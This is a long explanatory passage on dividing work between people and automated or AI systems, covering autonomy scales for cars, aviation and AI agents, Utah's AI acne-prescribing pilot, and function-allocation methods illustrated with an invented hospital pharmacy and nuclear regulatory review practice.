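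Defining a level of automation so that a person must monitor the system doesn't ensure that they will. In Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis, drivers of partially automated cars were more likely to look away from the road than people driving manually. They were responsible for watching the road, as at level 2, but some behaved as if they were at level 3, where drivers don't have to watch it while the system is driving.

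### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out three levels, each with two parts, in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning:

| Level | What the AI does | Authority the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps acquire and analyse information | Full |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the user decide | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts as the user directs | Full |
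| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts while the user supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the user if necessary | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The lower levels follow the types of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished. A display that predicts a conflict between two aircraft is at level 1A, and one that recommends a turn is at 1B, though a person acts in both cases. From 2A upwards, the levels differ mainly in how much authority the user keeps.

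EASA's definition of "cooperation" is less demanding than Hoc's. At level 2A, the AI helps users reach their own goals under a division of work fixed in advance. The AI and the user need not share an understanding of the situation. A program that configures an aircraft for landing whenever the pilot tells it to could qualify, even if it never adjusts to anything else the pilot does. Hoc would call that interaction, because neither party manages its interference with the other.

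"Collaboration", at level 2B, is closer to what Hoc meant by cooperation. The person and the AI share their awareness of the situation and can change their strategy and the division of work as they go. But EASA also requires a shared goal. Two drivers who make room for each other on a motorway cooperate in Hoc's sense, but they neither cooperate nor collaborate in EASA's. Readers who see an aviation system described as "cooperative" therefore need to check whose definition the writer is using.

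### AI agents

The best-known scale for AI agents sorts them by the part their user plays. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, illustrate it with one agent and one request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy:

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages |
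| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs and switch it off |

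Feng and his co-authors hold the model, its tools and its surroundings constant across the five levels. They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from ability, so a very capable agent can still be at level 1. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings.

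The test they suggest for assigning a level fits this idea badly. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at level 5. If it fails, a user gives it increasing help until it passes, and the amount of help determines its level. But an agent may need help because its designer made it ask or because it isn't good enough. A clumsy agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round and get a lower level, even though failing gives its user no more control over it. A certificate should depend on whether the agent stops when it is supposed to, including when it could finish the job without stopping.

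Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, proposed a second scale that runs in the opposite direction. Their Human Agency Scale goes from H1, where the AI does the task alone, to H5, where it can't function without continuous human involvement. They intended the scale to describe tasks as well as machines, and didn't consider a higher level better.

They used it to survey 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations during the first half of 2025. In 45.2% of the occupations, the level workers most often wanted was H3, the middle one. H3 is defined as an equal partnership in which the person and the AI together outperform either alone, so the definition includes both a division of work and its intended result. But the workers were asked how much collaboration a task would need, and H3 was the answer "moderate". Their choice shows that they wanted to stay involved, but not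 that the partnership would outperform the AI alone.

The scales differ in how much they settle:

| Scale | Who acts | Who monitors | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | Settled at each level | Settled | Settled |
| EASA | Settled by stage of work | Partly settled, through the user's authority | Mostly open |
| Feng and colleagues | Settled in broad terms | The user can watch, but need not | The user up to level 4; at level 5, only an off switch |
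| Human Agency Scale | Only how much the person contributes | Open | Open |

J3016 can be so definite partly because driving is one job, with one driver's seat. But the same AI agent may both write reports and move money.

### Measuring who does the work

Researchers and companies have started to measure how people and AI divide their work, but they count different things. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (November 2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues used an AI classifier to apply the Human Agency Scale to about 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from spring 2026. In 72% of them, the person led and the AI assisted, and in 18.2% the AI did all or nearly all of the work. The AI's share was highest for making presentations, at 58.7%, and was 4.9% for personal medical advice.

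The 72% figure may overstate how often people lead. The classifier's instructions define "human leads" as a case in which the AI needs human input to complete the task. Someone who asks for an essay and then types "shorter" three times might meet that definition, even though the AI supplied every idea. The researchers refined the instructions for each question until the classifier matched their own labels on ten conversations, which is a weak test. They also had no data from Claude Code or Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for longer independent work, so the result may not hold for agents.

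The study also found that people used answers unchanged in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13% of the highest-stakes ones. Almost every kind of task included conversations across the whole scale, so the level can't be inferred from the task alone.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate includes work that Claude led under human supervision, and it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

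Google DeepMind found that about 88% of changes to its code still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to an October 2026 report by the news site Decrypt.

Anthropic's 26% and the remaining 12% at DeepMind do not show that Anthropic had automated twice as much, because a change that Claude led with one sentence of direction from a person could count towards both Anthropic's 26% and DeepMind's 88%. The choice of unit matters just as much. If AI writes 12 of 100 equally long code changes alone, and people write 5% of the lines in the other 88, a company could truthfully report either that AI wrote about 96% of the code or that people took part in 88% of the changes.

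None of these figures shows who would have noticed a mistake, because a person may direct a change without reading the result, or read every line of a change that the AI started on its own.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a division of work that changes in stages. Since 5 October 2026, software from the company Nolla Health has issued first prescriptions for acne there. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history, and the AI scores the acne and picks a treatment. Physicians check its work less and less as the pilot grows, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026):

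| Patients | Physician's part | Nearest of Sheridan and Verplank's levels |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Reviews each prescription before it goes out | 5 |
| Next 400 | Reviews prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them | 7 |
| All later patients | Checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month | 7 for those in the sample, about 8 for the rest |

Becker's Hospital Review reported a weekly sample, not a monthly one, for the last stage.

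The large change comes after patient 100, when the physician can no longer stop a bad prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. The rating on the Human Agency Scale hardly changes, because the AI reads the photographs and chooses the drug in every stage. Feng's scale also fits this case poorly. The physician seems to go from approver to observer, but an observer can only read logs and switch the agent off, whereas a physician who finds a mistake could presumably change the treatment. Feng and colleagues also define the user as whoever makes the request, which here is the patient rather than the physician.

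Much of the protection comes from limits and checks that aren't part of any level. The AI can prescribe only eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* says that the agreement also excludes severe acne and patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, and requires the company to report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. Nolla's medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that patients also check in every week, and that those who aren't improving move to a human clinician.

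These limits matter because the stages will let some questionable prescriptions through. In Nolla's internal tests, the AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. If they disagree in 4% of real cases, then among the first 100 patients, physicians will catch about four prescriptions they would have written differently. Among the next 400, about 16 such prescriptions will go out before anyone reviews them. A week on the wrong acne cream may cause red, peeling skin, but the same schedule would be reckless for a drug that could kill someone within a week.

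The early stages are also too short to reveal rare errors. If physicians find no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 3%, and after 500 without one, it could still be about 0.6%. Later, physicians can miss errors because they review only a sample. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one particular dangerous error in every 200, a random 10% sample would have only about a 40% chance of including even one of those errors.

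Utah set stricter conditions for another company, Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to agree with physicians in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random samples replace full review only after the AI meets both thresholds. This is a better way to grant autonomy than counting patients, because a poor result stops the process. The first test alone would be weak. An AI that agreed with physicians 97% of the time would have about a 13% chance of passing it, but would almost certainly fail the second.

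Agreement also depends on who the physicians are. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the results for the first five months of that earlier pilot, and that the state has since begun an independent review. For Nolla, a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews.

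It is less clear who is responsible for Nolla's prescriptions than when they are reviewed. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, though no person writes it. If that clinician has to answer for a prescription that nobody could stop, the clinician is in Woods's double bind. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objects to AI practising medicine alone. He wants such systems to meet the same high standards as people and doubts that they can. The pilot could produce evidence on whether they can for mild acne, but not for medicine in general. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stresses that admitting a company to its test programme does not mean the state approves the product.

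### Shared words and graded duties

The best argument for scales is that people need to know their role when they work with a machine. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which users of AI agents were unsure of theirs. Some were wrong about when they had to take over, and hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do. A label with a fixed meaning, such as "approver", might have helped them.

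Levels also let a regulator or company set stricter requirements for machines that do more on their own. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) treats Feng's levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high. It requires documentation and logs for low-risk agents, then adds a kill switch at medium risk and outside validation at high risk. A company with hundreds of agents can't study each one in depth, but it can at least use a rule like this to decide where to start.

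Liu and colleagues score twelve features of the agent in addition to its autonomy level, including how closely people supervise it, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how many people an error would affect. A high score on any one feature puts the agent in the top tier. So an agent that asks its user about everything can still count as high risk if it handles irreversible payments. This is sensible, because close supervision doesn't make a payment easier to reverse.

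### One label for several divisions

Scales for AI agents do not yet use terms consistently. In Feng's scale, the consultant is the user, while in a scale by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the consultant is the AI. A manager who reads that a product works "at consultant level" could get the division of work backwards.

The word "user" leaves a more serious gap, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI. An agent at level 1, the most closely directed kind, could take all its orders from a second agent that no person is watching. A law that exempted level 1 agents from human oversight would then exempt a system with no human in it. Any rule that uses the scale should specify which roles a person must fill.

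A single level also combines permissions that need not go together. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) separates four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to break it into parts, to start new tasks, and to change who works with whom. An agent may or may not have each, which gives 16 combinations, but the paper's five levels cover only four of them. No level describes an agent that can start tasks but not carry them out, such as one that may open a new bug report but not fix the bug. The level does depend on the task and the situation, so the same agent can be at different levels within one project.

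Role names can also make a job look easier than it is. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object that formal descriptions of user roles leave out their mental demands. A good approver has to know the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee what the next step might cause. In practice, people face one request after another and stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Two agents at level 4 could differ greatly in safety if one needs approval twice a day and the other twice a minute.

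These objections apply more strongly to some scales than to others. J3016 works fairly well as a language for rules because each level is defined by the answers to the same three questions about one job. Rules for agents would work better if they stated those answers for each important function and used the level as a heading.

### What would show that a scale improves safety

A scale can't help much unless different people assign the same level to the same system. When AI experts in the 2025 survey by Shao and colleagues judged which Human Agency level was feasible for each task, their agreement was 0.51 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.67 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions. Levels that depend on stated duties, as in J3016, should be easier to agree on than levels that depend on a forecast of what AI can do.

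Everyone could apply a useless scale in the same way, so agreement doesn't show that a scale is useful. A fall in accidents after a regulator adopts levels would also be weak evidence, because the machines improve during the same years. A better test would randomly assign clinics that use the same prescribing AI to one of two sets of rules. One set would base the physicians' duties on the AI's level. The other would leave out levels and list who acts, who monitors and who is the fallback for each function. Both groups would get the same number of physician hours, so that extra checking couldn't explain a difference between them.

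The study would mainly measure how often a harmful prescription reaches a patient. If that happened in 1% of cases under one set of rules and 0.5% under the other, researchers would need about 4,700 prescriptions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the clinics differed much from each other. Planting errors in simulated cases would be quicker. About 80 planted errors per group would be enough to tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 80%.

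For cars, the experiment could be simpler. Researchers would tell some drivers that a feature is "level 2", tell others that they must watch the road the whole time, and give a third group both messages. They would then measure how often each group looked away and how quickly it reacted when the car missed a hazard. If adding the level number to the plain instruction made no difference, carmakers could use the number only in engineering documents instead of showing it on the dashboard.

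## How to design and evaluate a division of work

Before a hospital or carmaker can write down who acts, who monitors and who is the fallback, someone has to work out what the answers should be. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, looked at what had gone wrong with earlier divisions of work and derived five requirements for any new one:

1. Each person or machine can do every function it receives.
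2. Each can do its whole set of functions together, in realistic conditions.
3. The teamwork that the division creates is feasible.
4. The division fits the way the work changes over time.
5. It results from deliberate decisions early in the design.

A designer can use Feigh and Pritchett's requirements to reject bad drafts of a division of work. They proposed no procedure for finding the best division, and they did not expect any one division to suit all operations.

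The first requirement resembles the Fitts list but is stricter. Designers often ask only whether a machine can carry out a function in the expected conditions. When they give work to a colleague, they also consider whether that person can answer for the result. Because a machine can't answer for its results, a person has to, and that person needs time to supervise it.

Every division of work also creates new tasks. For example, a pilot who uses the autopilot to control speed has to enter a target speed and check that the aircraft reaches it. Functions that look separate on a list may also affect each other. If the pilot controls the aircraft's pitch and an automatic throttle controls its speed, each change of speed disturbs the pitch, and the pilot has to correct it.

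The fifth requirement is mostly about cost. By the time people can try out the finished software, changing who does what may be very expensive. The company may then leave the division as it is and try to make up for its faults with procedures and training.

### Two drafts for a hospital pharmacy

Take an invented hospital pharmacy, where one pharmacist and a computer program handle drug orders from the wards. The program can gather records, flag drugs that are harmful together, propose substitutes and release orders. The designer lists the functions, including any that arise only when something changes, and drafts two divisions:

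| Function | Approval draft | Veto draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the patient's records | Software | Software |
| Flag harmful combinations of drugs | Software | Software |
| Judge whether the order is safe for this patient | Pharmacist | Software |
| Propose a substitute | Software | Software |
| Agree on a change with the doctor | Pharmacist | Pharmacist |
| Release the order to the ward | Pharmacist | Software, after two minutes, unless the pharmacist objects |
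| Reconsider the order if a late test result arrives | Pharmacist | Software |

In both drafts, the pharmacist answers for every order that leaves the pharmacy.

There are 20 orders in a quiet hour and 60 in the hour after the morning ward round. Checking an order takes a minute and a half, and one order in ten also needs a five-minute call to the doctor. Late test results are rare enough to leave out of the calculation.

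The approval draft fails the second and fourth requirements because it overloads the pharmacist in the busy hour. That hour brings 120 minutes of work, so 60 minutes of work is still waiting when it ends. The pharmacist has only 20 minutes to spare in each quiet hour, so clearing the backlog takes three more hours, and some patients will get their antibiotics late. A daily average would not show this, because an eight-hour shift with one busy hour contains 400 minutes of work and the pharmacist has 480 minutes available.

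The veto draft has no queue, but in the busy hour calls take up 30 minutes. The pharmacist then has time to check only 20 of the 60 orders, and the other 40 go to the wards unchecked. About three orders arrive and leave during each call. The pharmacist is responsible for all of them, which is the double bind that Woods described.

A veto can also make work feel more hurried. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, used a nuclear simulator to compare software that waited for the operator's consent with software that acted unless the operator intervened. People sometimes responded faster when the software acted without waiting for consent, but in some scenarios they reported more time pressure and a higher workload, particularly on the simpler tasks.

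### Eight things to measure

*Measuring human-automation function allocation* (Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, 2014) proposes measures for eight possible problems with a division of work. The examples in the table come from the pharmacy's veto draft.

| What to measure | How | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Add up the actions each party has at each moment | Checking every order would take 120 minutes in the busy hour |
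| Mismatch between authority and responsibility | Count the functions that one party performs and another answers for, and the monitoring this causes | The software releases orders and the pharmacist answers for them |
| Coherence | Find the share of functions that belong wholly to one party | The pharmacist can veto a release but does not otherwise judge the order |
| Interruptions | Count how often the machine breaks into a person's work | A countdown starts during a call to a doctor |
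| Limits of the automation | Time how long the machine works outside the conditions it can handle | A patient's records have not arrived from another hospital |
| Stability of the person's work | Count the actions the person could not foresee | A doctor rings about an order the pharmacist has never seen |
| Room to adapt | Check whether the division still works when the person is rushed | The pharmacist cannot put off less urgent orders |
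| Overall performance | Measure the results that matter | Harmful orders reach a ward |

The measures can conflict, so Pritchett and colleagues recommend examining them together. A simple count also gives every mismatch the same weight. In the approval draft, the pharmacist is responsible for records that the software gathers, but can open a record during the check. The designer should therefore also ask how much of the machine's work the responsible person has time to check, which is a third of releases in the veto draft's busy hour.

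### Simulating a flight deck

Designers can estimate several of these measures before anyone builds the software. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, a report to NASA on a project that ended in 2010, Eric Johnson showed how to do this using simulated flights into Los Angeles.

The designer first lists every action in the work, with who does it, who is responsible for it, how long it takes, how important it is and when it is next due. The computer carries out whichever action is due soonest, works out when that action is due again and moves on to the next. The simulated pilot can do only a limited number of actions at once and postpones the least important when there are too many.

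Johnson's team compared four divisions in 90 simulated flights each, with complications such as a late descent or an unexpected tailwind:

| | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions the automation performs and the pilot answers for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Functions that belong wholly to one party | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Interruptions to checklists and briefings, per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

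None of the four divisions was best on every measure. The highly automated division gave the pilot the most monitoring to do, and the simulated pilot dropped some of it when busy. The mostly manual division had no mismatches but about one interruption per flight, probably because the speed strayed further from the plan and set off more warnings.

Johnson's team arrived at the zero by assuming that the autopilot is responsible for heading, speed and rate of descent, because regulators had certified it for these. If the pilot is responsible for them, as Hoc would insist, every count in the first row goes up by three. The coherence figures depend on how the team broke the work into 21 functions, so they are useful only for comparing divisions of work within the same model.

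The simulation can't show how real pilots behave. For example, the simulated pilot stopped some monitoring in its most rushed mode because the modellers had set it up to do so. But a simulation can show, without an experiment, that there isn't enough time for the work, as when a pharmacist has 120 minutes of tasks to do in an hour.

### Revising the pharmacy

In the revised design, the hospital classes an order as routine if it repeats a drug and dose that a pharmacist has already approved for the same patient, the records are complete, and no new test result affects it. The software releases routine orders at once and holds the rest until the pharmacist approves them. The pharmacist still deals with late test results.

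Suppose 70% of orders are routine. In the busy hour the pharmacist then has 18 orders to check and six calls to make, which takes 57 minutes. That leaves only three minutes for anything unexpected, so the designer looks at how the pharmacist, doctor and software work together. If the software sends the doctor the problem and the proposed substitute before the call, each call takes three minutes instead of five, and the total falls to 45 minutes.

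The pharmacist on duty is now responsible only for orders they have had time to check. The chief pharmacist is responsible for the routine rule, and can narrow it or switch it off. This removes the mismatch only if the chief pharmacist also has the time and data to see how well the rule works. Otherwise the hospital has moved the mismatch to someone who knows even less about each order.

The rule also has to account for the software's limits. An empty allergy field may mean the patient has no allergies or nobody asked. The software should hold the order unless someone has recorded which is true.

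The revision looks worse than the approval draft on the coherence measure, because neither judging nor releasing is now done entirely by one party. But the pharmacist handles each difficult order from the check to the release, which is probably easier than doing one step of every order.

### Where the views lead to different choices

A designer who compares abilities would measure whether people or the software are more accurate on each kind of order, and might leave some non-routine orders to the software. The 2000 procedure for choosing types and levels of automation leads to a design close to the revision, with more automation for low-risk releases than for high-risk ones.

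Hoc's account draws attention to clashes. For example, the software might release a routine repeat of a drug while the pharmacist and a doctor are agreeing to stop it. The remedy is to freeze all orders for that drug as soon as the pharmacist opens one. An interdependence analysis would show that the pharmacist has to see which records are missing, and that someone must be able to gather them if the software fails.

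Shneiderman's approach conflicts with the revision. He wants the person to keep the initiative, so the software might collect the routine orders in a batch and wait for the pharmacist to release them with one command. In the busy hour, reading all 42 orders at five seconds each would take three and a half minutes, which the pharmacist has time for. But a pharmacist who releases the batch without reading it is responsible for 42 unchecked orders, as in the veto draft.

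Automatic release is the better starting point because it doesn't give the false impression that someone has checked. The hospital should switch to batches if a test shows that five seconds is enough for pharmacists to catch errors.

### How nuclear regulators review a design

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a detailed procedure for reviewing such choices, set out in *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711; O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012). It covers twelve parts of a design programme, including function allocation, and ranges from lessons learned at earlier plants to monitoring after start-up.

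A company has to give a reason for each allocation. It might automate the response to a failed pump because operators could not react within seconds, or leave a function to people because it needs judgment or keeps them aware of the plant's state. The company also has to account for the work of monitoring the automation and taking over from it. It then considers all the staff's tasks as a whole, since functions that are each reasonable may interfere with one another. The NRC expects the company to keep this analysis up to date until the plant closes.

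Guidance on dividing work between people and machines comes mainly from research in the 1980s and 1990s, which reviewed methods from 1951 to 1982, according to *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms*, a set of slides by Dickerson, an NRC researcher. Dickerson's group screened 8,729 citations and studied 123 sources to find out whether more advanced automation requires new methods. They concluded "Not necessarily", partly because people can still lose skill and awareness when a machine does more. The questions in the older methods are therefore still worth asking, although what machines do well has changed.

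### Testing the pharmacy before release

The hospital can borrow much of its evaluation from the NRC's validation rules, under which crews work through realistic events in a simulator. Its simulator would be a copy of the pharmacy system that cannot send anything to a ward.

The hospital should test the pharmacists alone, the software alone, and the two together under the revised division, all on the same past orders. It should allow equal pharmacist hours with and without the software because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a comparison has to separate the benefit of an arrangement from the benefit of extra resources. If the two together do no better than the software alone, the pharmacists may be correcting too few errors to make up for the good decisions they overturn.

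Some of the held orders contain a planted mistake that the software has missed. These mistakes should be rare, because people who find one every few minutes start looking for them. If one order in 50 contains a mistake, each of 12 pharmacists has to check 500 orders to meet ten mistakes, which takes about twelve and a half hours. If they catch 80% of the 120 mistakes, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, and somewhat more if some pharmacists catch many more than others.

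The NRC warns companies against testing mainly with events that they expect to go well, are easy to simulate or follow the textbook. It wants them to include failed displays, faulty automation, tired staff and a sudden rush after a quiet spell. One example is a leak in a steam generator when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have failed. The remaining signs are slight and could have other causes. A similar case for the pharmacy is a patient whose kidneys are failing but whose latest blood test results aren't back yet.

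**Experienced users.** The NRC wants licensed operators in these tests, not trainers or engineers. The operators should not belong to the design organisation or have taken part in earlier tests, and they should not be the best crews available. The people who run the tests must have had no part in the design. For the pharmacy, this means testing with ordinary pharmacists, including some who work nights, at normal and minimum staffing.

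The hospital sets the pass marks before it sees any results. The NRC allows a company to base them on an engineering requirement, an existing system, the record of many earlier systems or expert judgment. The hospital could require that the new division of work let through no more harmful orders than the present one, and that urgent drugs arrive within 30 minutes in the busy hour.

### The skill people keep

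None of these tests shows what happens to the pharmacists after a year. In *The generative paradox*, Trifonov and Levit (2026) argue that a division of work affects what people can still do on their own, and that this should be one of the goals of its design. They call this developmental function allocation. It means asking which ability the work should develop, who does the reasoning that matters for that ability, and what the person can do when the help is gone.

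Evidence from education is mixed. In one field experiment, unrestricted access to AI improved students' mathematics while they had it but left them worse at mathematics once it was removed. A version with limits that teachers helped design avoided most of this loss. In another study, a carefully designed AI tutor helped physics students learn a great deal. So the effect depends on which part of the work the AI takes over. Handing over routine calculation may do no important harm, but handing over the diagnosis may remove practice that people need.

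In the pharmacy, it is worth protecting pharmacists' skill at judging whether a combination of drugs matters for a particular patient and at choosing a substitute, but not their skill at gathering records. The hospital could have pharmacists enter their own choice on some held orders before the software shows its proposal. The revised division leaves them 45 minutes free in a quiet hour, so they would have time for this. Trifonov and Levit warn that a leading question can give away the answer, so the software should not offer a shortlist with only one sensible option.

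They propose this in a position paper and have not yet tested whether holding back help in this way preserves skill, so the hospital should measure it. Pharmacists would judge new cases without the software before it is introduced, and again six and twelve months later. The hospital would compare their results with those of pharmacists at sites that had not yet adopted it. To detect a fall from 85% to 75% correct, it would need about 250 judgements in each group if each came from a different pharmacist, and more if, as planned, each pharmacist supplied several.

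Trainees need a separate test, because one that measures only decline would miss skills they never acquired. The fair comparison is with trainees who learned under the old division of work.

### Monitoring after release

The NRC requires a plan for monitoring staff performance, starting when fuel is first loaded. Companies are to follow trends, watch the most safety-critical actions most closely, and find and correct any decline before it endangers the plant. They can use regular simulator training to monitor performance in events too rare or dangerous to observe.

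Each month, the hospital would have a second pharmacist recheck a random sample of the software's routine releases without seeing the software's flags. It would also record how long pharmacists spend on the orders they approve. If the typical time fell from 90 seconds to 10, the approvals would probably have become a formality, even if nobody had yet come to harm. If the hospital found a harmful routine release, it would suspend the rule for that kind of drug until it found the cause.

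### Software that changes every month

One objection is that this process takes too long, since a new version of the software may arrive every month while the skill study lasts a year. The objection is partly right, because a new version may make different mistakes, which pharmacists may miss even if they caught the old ones.

But a new version doesn't always change the division of work. The calculation for the busy hour still holds if the pharmacist's tasks and the number of orders stay the same. The skill study also remains largely valid, because skill probably depends more on what the pharmacists have stopped doing than on which version does it for them.

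The hospital can quickly test the software alone by running each new version on 3,000 past orders and comparing its decisions with the old version's. If 2% differ, pharmacists have 60 orders to examine, which takes about an hour and a half. The hospital should also repeat the planted-error test on a smaller scale, using mistakes the new version makes. Errors common to both versions won't show up in the comparison, so the monthly sample is still necessary.

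Nuclear regulators also match the evaluation effort to the change. The NRC expects a full validation when a modification alters the staff's tasks or makes them more demanding, but may not need one for a minor change. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) concentrates reviews of new kinds of reactor on the features that matter most for safety, but still requires function allocation. This guidance was developed for reactors with lower expected risks, but a hospital could apply the same principle to software that changes quickly.

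However, small changes can add up. The NRC warns that many separate modifications can leave a control room with inconsistent controls and staff with too little training to use them. If each monthly version changes 2% of the pharmacy software's decisions, and the changes are independent, more than a fifth of the decisions will have changed at least once within a year. The hospital should therefore compare each new version with both the previous month's version and the last one it fully validated.

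The hospital doesn't have to install every version either. Waiting is risky only if the new version corrects a dangerous fault. In that case the hospital could install it at once and suspend automatic release until the tests are finished. Checking every order would then take one pharmacist 36 minutes in a quiet hour. The busy hour would require 108 minutes of work, so the hospital would have to bring in a second pharmacist.
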